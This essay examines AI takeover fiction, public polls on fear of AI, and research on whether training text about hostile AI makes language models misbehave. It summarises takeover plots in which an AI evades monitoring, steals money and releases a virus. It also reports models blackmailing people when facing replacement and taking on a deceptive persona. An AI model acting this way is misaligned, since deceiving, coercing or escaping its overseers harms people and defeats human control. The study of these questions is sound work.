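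Copies of the public version find one another and steal cryptocurrency to rent computers for a larger, unmonitored Sable. They also recruit people, some of whom think Sable is their boyfriend. Sable can't kill everyone yet, because nobody would be left to keep the electricity on. Instead, it releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and gives its victims, on average, twelve kinds of cancer a month later. Desperate for treatments, people hand over huge amounts of computing power and let AI do the jobs of people who are sick. Once Sable has made itself superintelligent and no longer needs human workers, it either kills everyone directly or builds so much industry that the waste heat kills them.

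Sable's final goal hardly affects the plot. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training will leave an AI with aims its makers never intended, much as evolution favoured having children but produced people who use contraception. Elsewhere in the book they imagine Mink, a chatbot whose makers train it to keep users chatting. Once it is superintelligent, Mink might cage people and make them chat all day. It might also prefer artificial partners to human ones, or meaningless strings of letters to any conversation, and in either case it would have no use for people.

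Yudkowsky and Soares claim much less for their plot than Kokotajlo and colleagues do for theirs. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says they are careful to deny that events will go this way in particular. They use the story to show that a mind much cleverer than any human could find some way to win. The reviewer accepted that point easily, as a parent who had watched small children plan deceptions and not realise what would give them away.

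The reviewer objected that Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue that a superintelligence must have long-term goals of its own, when many people expect only a much better version of ChatGPT. She also objected that they assume waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. She thought the weakest part of the book was the idea that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight, and Sable's story depends on something close to that idea.

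The method that makes Sable so clever in a single run seemed to Alexander like a deus ex machina, an invention that conveniently turns a gradual danger into a sudden one. He also complained that each further twist gives readers another chance to dismiss the story as crazy. He thinks the story is still answering critics from about 2005, who doubted that anyone would connect a dangerous AI to the internet, although companies now do this without being tricked. Alexander isn't a neutral judge, because he helped to write the rival story, which he praises for being boring. But his complaint is fair, because an argument that some route to takeover exists doesn't benefit from an unusually complicated example.

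### Why a good story is weak evidence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described *good-story bias* in a 2002 paper on the ways humanity might die out. People's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films and novels, so they probably overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories. Bostrom pointed out that films hardly ever show humanity going extinct suddenly, with no warning and nothing to take its place. Such an extinction might be more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. Sable's story has a secret plan and a series of narrow escapes, and even *AI 2027*, despite its boring parts, has a whistleblower and a close vote.

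In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied a related mistake, which they called the *conjunction fallacy*. People often judge a prediction more probable when a detail is added to it, but an added detail can never make a prediction more probable, because it is one more thing that has to come true. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, presumably because the invasion gave them a reason for the break.

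A scenario consists almost entirely of details. Lifland acknowledged in episode 50 (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that a vague forecast is more likely to come true. But he said that working out the details gives people specific claims to examine, even if a particular claim is improbable.

Suppose that a takeover story has eight steps, and that each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. Every step seems likely. The chance of the whole chain is

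0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

or about 17 per cent. A reader who nods at each step may finish the story thinking it probable, when on the reader's own figures it will fail about five times in six.

The reply is that many different chains could lead to the same end. If there are five, each with a 17 per cent chance and each independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.17)⁵ ≈ 0.60

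or about 60 per cent. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares can shrug off doubts about cancer viruses. They are confident of the result and not of the route, in the way that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will make. The comparison leaves out that beginners have lost to champions countless times, whereas nobody has a record of games against a superintelligence.

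Real chains are also not independent of one another. Agent-4 and Sable take different routes, but in both stories a company builds an AI that far outthinks people, training gives it the wrong aims, its makers fail to stop it, and people supply the computers and robots that make humans unnecessary. If engineers learned to give AIs exactly the aims they intended, both stories would fail. The table shows the effect of such shared steps on five chains of eight steps, where each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening.

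| Steps that all five chains share | Chance that at least one chain is completed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 8 | 17% |

With four shared steps, the chance that all four happen is 41 per cent. Adding more plots can't raise the total probability above that, because every plot needs those steps. Critics of takeover stories should therefore concentrate on the steps the stories share. Takeovers of the kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which no AI schemes against anyone, share fewer steps with Sable's and would add more to the total.

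Multiplying the chances of each step can also make an event look too unlikely. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, and put his chances at about 2 per cent, roughly the odds of winning six coin tosses in a row. Trump won, and clearing the early hurdles had made the later ones easier. Yudkowsky uses this case to warn against breaking an event into many stages and giving each a modest chance. If success at the early steps of a takeover raises the chance of each step from 80 to 95 per cent, the whole chain has a 66 per cent chance.

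Alexander, who puts the risk of catastrophe below 25 per cent, thinks it is hard to choose figures that leave less than a 5 to 10 per cent chance of the full nightmare within ten years. He doesn't show the calculation, but a sceptic who gave each of the eight steps only a 50 per cent chance would get 0.4 per cent. The result depends mostly on the probabilities people give the steps, which a story can't supply, though it can help people see what the steps are.

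### Who benefits from the story

In October 2026, Charlie Jane Anders spoke with Ted Chiang on charliejane about her worry over technology companies borrowing science fiction. The worry is also political, because a writer who imagines a machine with thoughts and feelings may unintentionally help companies persuade the public that they are about to build one.

Chiang quotes a 2024 essay by Ali Alkhatib, who describes AI as a political project to move authority away from individuals and towards centralised power. Chiang finds this description useful because AI's promoters call it a mere tool, like a hammer, but also insist that it will transform the world as no hammer could. He finds it easy to see how AI helps capital against labour and very hard to see the reverse.

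On this view, when a machine in a story decides to take over, readers may forget to ask who built it, who owns it, who profited and who could have refused. The objection applies strongly to novels in which the machine is the only narrator, since it has good reason to make itself the most important character. It applies less to *AI 2027*, where executives and politicians make the decisive choices. When China offers concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he nods. In the other ending, a few people control the superintelligence.

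The charge that these stories give AI companies free publicity is harder to rebut. Kokotajlo and colleagues begin by reporting that the heads of three AI companies expect human-level AI within five years. They call it a grave mistake to dismiss this as hype, and say they don't want to hype AI themselves. A company looking for investors could quote most of their first chapters. Their policy proposals suit such a company less well. In July 2026 the same team proposed a "verified slowdown" under an international agreement, as reported in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). In September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project.

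The main defence of such stories is that they make a neglected risk easier to imagine. The reviewer at The Argument believes AI companies mostly escape accountability because their stated plans sound too ludicrous for people to recognise as dangerous. Kokotajlo and colleagues include this problem in their plot: most officials underestimate superintelligence in May 2027, partly because it sounds like science fiction. A story can help people overcome that reaction by showing an ordinary office, a memo and a vote. But this would work just as well if the danger were imaginary, so readers still have to ask how likely each step is.

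## What the public believes about takeover, and what fiction adds

A takeover novel can sell well even if no one believes its plot, and people who have never read one may still fear a takeover. An author may write about rebellious machines because people already fear them, so the book reflects that fear rather than causing it. A novel may also frighten readers who had never thought about a takeover. Or it may do neither, because readers can enjoy a machine revolt for its villain and its fight, as they enjoy a ghost story without believing in ghosts.

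Public nervousness about AI and the existence of frightening books about it are consistent with all three explanations. Dates could help separate them if either the fear or the stories clearly came first. Comparing fans with everyone else helps less, since people who already worry about machines may seek out books about them. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign who gets the story, so that any later difference between the groups comes from the story or from chance.

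The dates do little to show whether fiction started the public's fear of takeover. Oxford University Press (2018) quotes newspapers from Alan Turing's day, which warned that people might die out as "victims of their own brain products" or end up as "moronic button-pushers" serving an "aristocracy of super-minds". Journalists found an early model of Turing's ACE computer almost as frightening as the atom bomb. These reports appeared decades before *The Terminator* (1984), so the film can't have started the fear. But Čapek's play about robots that kill people had been around since the 1920s, and the journalists may well have been thinking of it.

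Earlier periods had stories about intelligent machines too. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) starts with the *Iliad*, in which the smith god Hephaestus has intelligent, perfectly loyal attendants made of gold. Medieval legends about a bronze head that could answer any question end badly, sometimes with a terrified layperson destroying the head.

It is hard to find people today who don't know the takeover plot, so researchers will struggle to compare them with people who do. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of a list of films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey they cite, 58 per cent said that they got information about AI from films, television and social media, though that answer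 doesn't separate fiction from news.

### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, of the University of Cambridge, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope it will free them from work, but fear becoming redundant. They hope it will satisfy their desires, but fear that they will then stop needing one another. They also hope it will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn against them, a pair that Cave and Dihal call dominance and uprising.

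Each hope about AI turns into its paired fear when people lose control. People hope for a weapon that obeys its owner, for example, and fear the same weapon choosing its own targets. The two researchers argue that "the conditions required to fulfil each hope also make a dystopian future possible", so a writer who starts with either the hope or the fear can easily get to the other.

Takeover novels draw on all four pairs, although only uprising sounds like a takeover. Alfvén's computers take power by making life easier. Béchard's machine shuts people into worlds built to please them, and Shusterman's Thunderhead governs people who have abolished natural death. A poll limited to machines turning on their makers will miss the fears behind those books.

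The map shows what writers imagine, but it can't show how many readers agree with them. It also covers stories from the English-speaking West and mixes novels with non-fiction. One speaker at the Royal Society's workshops provided a check from a much larger body of material, analysing a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and finding that control, or the loss of it, recurs in films about AI. Members of the public had also raised control when the Society brought them together with scientists to discuss machine learning. But this match fits all three explanations. The Society also states that narratives affect how people see technology, relying mainly on discussion among the 150 or so experts who attended.

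### What people in Britain thought in 2019

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), turned the eight hopes and fears into short statements and showed them to an online panel in the UK. They weighted the 1,078 responses to match the population. Respondents said whether they had heard each idea before, then rated it from 1 to 10 on two scales, concerned to excited and unlikely to likely. The table counts only scores of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10.

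| Idea | What AI might do, in brief | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Do more everyday tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | Replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Dominance | Strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising | Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
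| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | Please us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Immortality | Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

The uprising figures are not a good measure of belief in takeover, because the full statement people rated was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." The wording leaves out any revolt and leaves open what kind of power the computers would have. Someone thinking of chess, or of how much a bank's computers know about its customers, could have called it very likely. The 30 per cent who did so may therefore include many people who expected no takeover. More than half gave the statement neither a high nor a low score. Only about a fifth of each age group expected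 to feel its effects in their lifetime.

Slightly more respondents worried about machines that replace people, or make better company than people do, than about machines that overpower people. Cave and colleagues admit that their statements about replacement and company overlap, since both mention relationships, so the exact ranking doesn't mean much. They were surprised that the idea of a machine as the perfect friend worried far more people than it excited, because they had written that statement to sound wholly pleasant.

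In the survey, 622 people wrote how they would describe AI to a friend, and 14 of them (about 2 per cent) mentioned fiction. The titles they gave were all films or television series, with no novels, and the most common was Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, with six mentions. Cave and colleagues consider 14 answers too few to support a conclusion, and people often can't say where their ideas came from. But a quarter of the answers described AI as robots, an idea many people could have picked up from films or television.

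More men than women had heard of the idea of an AI uprising, 48 per cent against 39. Cave and colleagues suggest that this is because science fiction has mostly been aimed at adolescent boys. People with more education and income were also more likely to know the idea than people with less, 47 per cent against 39. Tabloid newspapers often put a picture of the Terminator beside harmless news about AI, but if those pictures were spreading the fear, one would expect people with less education and income to be the more likely to know the idea.

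When the subject turned to who controls AI, people talked about other people rather than machines. About 62 per cent disagreed that they could influence its development. An eighty-year-old asked who would listen to someone of that age. Others said that companies would go ahead regardless, or that governments were "too weak to reel in the maniacs" building it. These respondents already felt that control was out of their hands.

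### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters had been asking about extinction for some years by then. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported a British Science Association poll in which 36 per cent of people in Britain thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. But 60 per cent thought robots and AI would mean fewer jobs within ten years. More than 2,000 people responded, according to Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity*.

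American polls in 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, gave higher figures. Monmouth University asked 805 adults early that year how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Fifty-five per cent were very or somewhat worried, up from 44 per cent in 2015. In April, the polling company YouGov asked more than 20,000 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. Monmouth's figure is probably higher partly because a possible threat is a milder idea than the end of the human race. The pollsters' different methods may also have contributed.

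A third approach is to ask people to compare AI with other dangers. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction, only about 4 per cent chose AI, far fewer than chose nuclear war. This is consistent with the other polls, because a person can be somewhat concerned about AI and still think nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction. But it does show that asking about AI alone prompts people to worry about it.

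The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. People can hold that view without expecting a takeover.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British Science Association, UK, 2016 | Whether AI threatens humanity's long-term survival | 36% think so |
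| Monmouth, US, early 2023 | Worry that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | The most likely cause of human extinction, from a list | About 4% choose AI |
| Future of Life Institute, US, autumn 2025 | What should happen with superhuman AI | 64% say wait for proof of safety, or never build it |

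None of these questions distinguishes between the plots that novelists use. A respondent who ticks "very concerned" could be picturing a machine that hates people, one that misreads an instruction, a society that has forgotten how to manage without computers, or a dictator with a robot army. Other polls suggest that machine malice is not the main worry. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults, 77 per cent worried about AI being used to stir up political chaos and 71 per cent about it putting too many people out of work permanently. The first worry is about people misusing AI. The second is closer to Alfvén's novel than to *Robopocalypse*, although losing a job differs from losing control of a society.

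The word "control" can also mislead. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reported in April 2025 that 55 per cent of US adults wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives. They were thinking of a hospital or an employer using AI on them, not of switching off a superintelligence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) reports that most research on public attitudes treats AI as one thing, although people feel differently about its different uses.

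When people describe their feelings about AI in their own words, takeover is one worry among many. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019 and asked what feelings they associated with AI. The coders used 92 labels to sort the answers, and one of them was "AI takes over". Most of the common answers fell into four groups: exciting, useful, worrying and futuristic. Worry was prominent in the United States, Canada and Australia, and excitement in India, Brazil and Nigeria.

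That pattern is weak evidence against the idea that Hollywood creates the fear, since Hollywood films play in Lagos and Mumbai too. It is weak because the countries surveyed differ in many other ways, and the survey panels in the poorer ones mostly reached people in cities who were already online.

All of these polls came before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Until then, people who worried about AI systems breaking out of a test had to take their examples from films or researchers' scenarios.

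### Experiments on viewers and readers

Paul Scharre, an American writer on military technology, wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. The Estonian defence research centre ICDS (2018) quotes him as "continually struck" by how much the films influence the debate. Two political scientists, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, tested part of this idea on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans.

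Young and Carpenter describe their experiment in Good Authority. All the participants gave their opinion of autonomous weapons and said which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, so that they would already be thinking about robots when asked about the weapons. They also called the weapons "killer robots" for some participants and not for others.

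Neither change made a significant difference overall. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that the "killer robots" label didn't alter opinion, and she concluded that campaigners against the weapons were channelling public concern rather than manufacturing it. In the newer experiment, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than others, and more opposed still if they had answered the film questions first.

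People choose to be science fiction fans, so the fans may have disliked such weapons for some reason other than the fiction, such as following technology more closely. But the order of the questions was random, so the extra opposition among fans who had just been thinking about films looks like a real effect of fiction. That result comes from a small part of the sample, though, and such results often fail to replicate.

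"No significant effect" also rules out less than it seems to. If about half of people oppose the weapons, a simple comparison between two groups of 500 has roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of nine percentage points, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a difference of five. Young and Carpenter can be fairly confident that reminding people of films doesn't transform public opinion, but they could easily have missed a small effect. The fans' reaction would also hardly show in the overall result. If one person in ten is a fan and fiction makes fans 20 points more hostile, overall opinion moves by two points.

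The biggest limitation is that everyone in the experiment already knew about killer robots. Young and Carpenter measured the effect of reminding people of films, not the effect the films had when people first saw them, perhaps in childhood.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from problems that AI already causes, as many critics of that talk believe. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI. Some headlines presented it as a catastrophic risk, others described its present effects on society, and others described its benefits.

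The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but left their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation as high as before. Present harms still worried them much more. The experiments measured opinion within a few minutes of reading, so they give little evidence about whether the change would last. They also give little evidence about whether a story would have the same effect, because headlines are presented as true, while readers know that a novelist has made everything up.

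When Hoes announced the result, she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomes the finding but calls her phrase totally inappropriate. The disagreement is about politeness, but calling a danger science fiction is also an easy way to dismiss it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the end of humanity with their own lives. In their view, people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for organisations that design campaigns, so they know the practical problem well but have an interest in which answer is accepted. Their argument is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result,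 since a headline might frighten people without leading them to act.

Two other studies used real works of fiction. In the first, one group watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and another group watched a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what a humanoid is, and people with a clearer idea were also more willing to buy or use one. The difference was still there two weeks later. Some films about robots can therefore make people more open to them.

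The other work, *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), reports three experiments on dystopian stories, including *The Hunger Games*, in which teenagers fight to the death for a tyrant's entertainment. The stories made people about eight percentage points more likely to say that radical political action, especially violence, can be justified, but didn't reduce their trust in their government. People seem to have become more willing to excuse such action without changing their beliefs about what was happening around them.

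Novels with AI narrators spend most of their length on excuses, so they may affect whether readers excuse a takeover without changing how likely they think one is. A poll about likelihood could miss that effect entirely. In *The Hunger Games*, the reader sides with a girl who resists a ruler, while the speaker in a machine's memoir is often the ruler. Readers' willingness to excuse a character might therefore help either the ruler or those who resist.

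### Why the bad future is easier to describe

The most detailed account of how people use fiction is *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), an interview study of 60 students at universities in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed half of the students in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the other half in 2024 and 2025. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and then a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what they really expected.

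The students readily described bad futures that resembled films, with uprisings, machine dictatorships, and people with nothing left to do. One just answered, "Like the Matrix!" and assumed the interviewer would understand. About a third used a film as shorthand in this way. Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction unprompted at some point, although only 15 said they liked it. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students denied that science fiction had influenced them, but seven of them had already mentioned it.

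The students' descriptions of good futures were short and domestic. They hoped for better hospitals and robots that would wash the dishes. Their accounts of machines conquering the world had a plot, characters and a setting, which the good futures mostly lacked. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and blame a shortage of stories about good futures. One student attributed it to the needs of storytelling, since a world where everyone is satisfied offers less drama.

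The students mostly didn't expect the films to come true. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The rest believed it contained some truth, though one called it "terribly amplified". They thought any machine takeover would be a hundred or two hundred years away. A few had become more cheerful about AI because they found the films so excessive.

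German evidence points to the same separation between disliking a future and expecting it. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 people about 71 things that AI might do within ten years, from creating jobs to perceiving humans as a threat. Each person rated 15, so about 230 people judged each one. Perceived risks and benefits explained nearly all the differences in how good or bad people considered a prediction, while its perceived likelihood made no significant difference. A reader's horror at JENNI or Colossus therefore doesn't show that the reader expects either.

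This helps explain why the polls and the experiments seem to disagree about fiction. A film may have little effect on how probable a person thinks a takeover is, but still shape how they picture one when a pollster mentions it. The interviews can't prove that those pictures came from films. Vicsek and Pinter asked for a bad future "to which robots and artificial intelligence contribute", and the mention of robots may have prompted students to think of films. The sample was also a small group of young, educated people, and the two rounds involved different students.

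Students in the later round drew less on films and more on their own experience with ChatGPT, and they talked more about misinformation, jobs and fairness. Some found the films less convincing after using a real system, while others thought the films might be partly right, given how fluently a program could already talk.

Vicsek and Pinter worry that fiction ties danger to a distant future of robot armies, so that nearer and duller problems get less attention. They also raise the opposite worry, that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues more hopefully that stories let the public examine a far-fetched fear and either drop it or begin to take it seriously. The students did some of this when they separated the kernel of truth from the exaggeration. But a story can only help with this if it gives readers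 something to examine. Readers learn more about how a takeover could happen from the order of events in *Colossus* than from the word "Skynet".

### The experiment that is missing

No experiment appears to have tested how AI-narrated takeover novels affect readers. The closest research on narration concerns inanimate objects in general. In one such study, 200 readers found stories with inanimate characters less engaging than stories with living ones. Readers might also find an AI narrator less engaging, though telling its story in the first person, at length and without interruption, might help.

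The two versions of *Demon Seed* differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the narrator's voice. A proper test would need two accounts of the same takeover, with the same events and deaths, one told by the machine and the other by a human historian. Each account would go to a different group of readers, and a third group would read about something unrelated, such as the sea. Researchers would then ask how likely such a takeover is and whether the machine was right, and repeat both questions some weeks later. If the machine's voice affects readers' judgement of the machine more than their expectation of a takeover, the two takeover groups will differ only in their answers to the second question.

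Such a study would also have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 35 per cent in the share of readers who side with the machine, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each of three groups, and all of these more than 4,000 readers would have to finish the book.

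## When AI systems learn from takeover fiction

Since 2025, several research groups have changed the text about AI in language models' training data and measured how the models behave afterwards. They want to know whether stories about hostile machines could make real ones more hostile. People who have never heard of a robot revolt would be hard to find, but researchers can train a model on text that leaves such stories out.

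### How a story could turn into behaviour

Language models learn to predict text that includes novels, film summaries and online arguments about dangerous AI. To predict what HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, does next, a model has to learn how such characters act. Developers then train the model to speak as one character, a helpful AI assistant. They can't show it how the assistant should behave in every situation, so in unfamiliar ones it has to draw on the text it learned from earlier.

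The assistant is an AI, so text about AIs is an obvious source for the model's predictions about how it will behave. If that text is full of machines that deceive their makers and resist being switched off, the model may predict that the assistant would do the same. The assistant would then behave that way, because the model's predictions determine what it says and does.

Training a model on descriptions of a chatbot can be enough to make it behave like that chatbot. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* mentions a model that researchers trained on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Branwen's HQU worked out the odds that it was Clippy, but a real model could adopt a role without such a calculation.

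Alex Turner, who works at Google DeepMind, hypothesises that training on text about misaligned AI makes models less aligned. The text can be research papers and blog posts as well as fiction. He called this effect self-fulfilling misalignment in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), posted under the name TurnTrout. He told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that misbehaving models often do what people online had predicted. Those people may have been right, researchers may look only for the behaviour they expect, or the predictions may have helped to cause the behaviour.

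Anthropic found that early versions of Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's published research, probably because they had trained on transcripts from that research. The transcripts weren't fiction, but they described in great detail an AI deceiving its makers. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour.

### Models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models for about $35,000 each. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which makes them far smaller than the models companies sell. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and they differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data.

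The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI, along with text about intelligent non-human villains such as HAL, which together made up about 9 per cent of the data. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs facing serious decisions behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). These documents included mock research papers, news articles, film plots and passages of science fiction.

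The test had 4,174 questions. Each put an AI in a difficult situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned but, like avoiding shutdown, useful for almost any goal. One question, from *AI 2027*, put the model in Agent-4's position and had it choose between designing a successor that shared its developers' goals and designing one that secretly shared Agent-4's own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the invented documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether an effect spread to new situations.

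| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions | Article questions after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The filtered model gives the best evidence about the effect of what people have already written. Removing that text cut misaligned answers by about a third on the article questions and by nearly half on the textbook questions. The added bad examples give weaker evidence, because they raised the rate on the article questions by only six points, to roughly 50%, and made no difference on the textbook questions. Good examples had by far the largest effect.

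The last column shows results after Tice and colleagues trained all four models as assistants and prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had been trained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in later training.

Timing mattered, however. When the researchers added the bad examples only in the last 1 per cent of the original training, misaligned answers rose to 74 per cent, and 43 per cent remained after assistant training. In a forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, the team also reported that further harmless training made models drift back towards their earlier rates. Assistant training may therefore hide what a model learned from its reading without replacing it.

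These results don't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed news and research about AI along with the novels. Tice and colleagues also tried adding only stories, to encourage good behaviour. One set rewrote books such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a happy and steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than documents about specific dilemmas, but those documents also resembled the test more closely. The researchers point out that much of a story is about scenery, plot and other characters. For the same reason, a novel about a hostile machine may influence a model less than a short article about one.

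### OpenAI's replication

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), a team at OpenAI tried some of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o4-mini. The team trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. They left out safety training, which might have hidden any differences.

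On the multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. The order did not hold in tests that were less like the documents. In most of the conversation tests, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In one test, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs behaved best. When the models carried out tasks as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

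OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have mattered more than whether the AIs in them behaved well. The team added a modest amount of text at only one stage, so adding more, or adding it earlier, might have had more effect. But companies now train their strongest models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues did not include, so OpenAI's result is probably the better guide to those models.

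### Anthropic blames the internet

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces. According to Fortune (2025), models that normally refuse harmful requests sometimes turned to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when they had no ethical way to meet their goals. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports blackmail rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4, 95 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in one scenario where the model faced replacement.

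Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that science fiction about AI rebellions might lead models to rebel, as the critical post *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* recounts. In February, three Anthropic researchers reported that AI assistants early in their training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips. This is good evidence that models pick up ideas from writing about AI, because a developer is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

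In May, Anthropic posted on X that Claude's blackmail attempts originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The news soon picked up the claim, for example in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the claim, says more cautiously that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

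Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, and little of it covered the role the model had in the test, an agent with an email account. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated its instructions as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits their explanation.

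They then had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The stories were clearly fictional and did not target blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them, about as much text as a hundred novels, significantly reduced bad behaviour. In a larger experiment that combined stories with documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Improvements from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

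Training Claude on examples of good behaviour worked better when the examples included the reasons for it. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in their tests, bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, it fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas worked at least as well and took far less text. Claude Opus 4.5, released after Anthropic had changed its training, showed no bad behaviour on these tests, though the researchers warn that it might still misbehave in situations they haven't tried.

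They value stories because a narrator can explain why a character acts and describe its state of mind. An AI-narrated takeover novel also does this, but to defend the opposite behaviour. Proteus explains itself for a whole book, while the robots in a film summary only attack. If models learn more from reasons than from actions alone, Proteus might be the worse influence. No experiment appears to have tested this.

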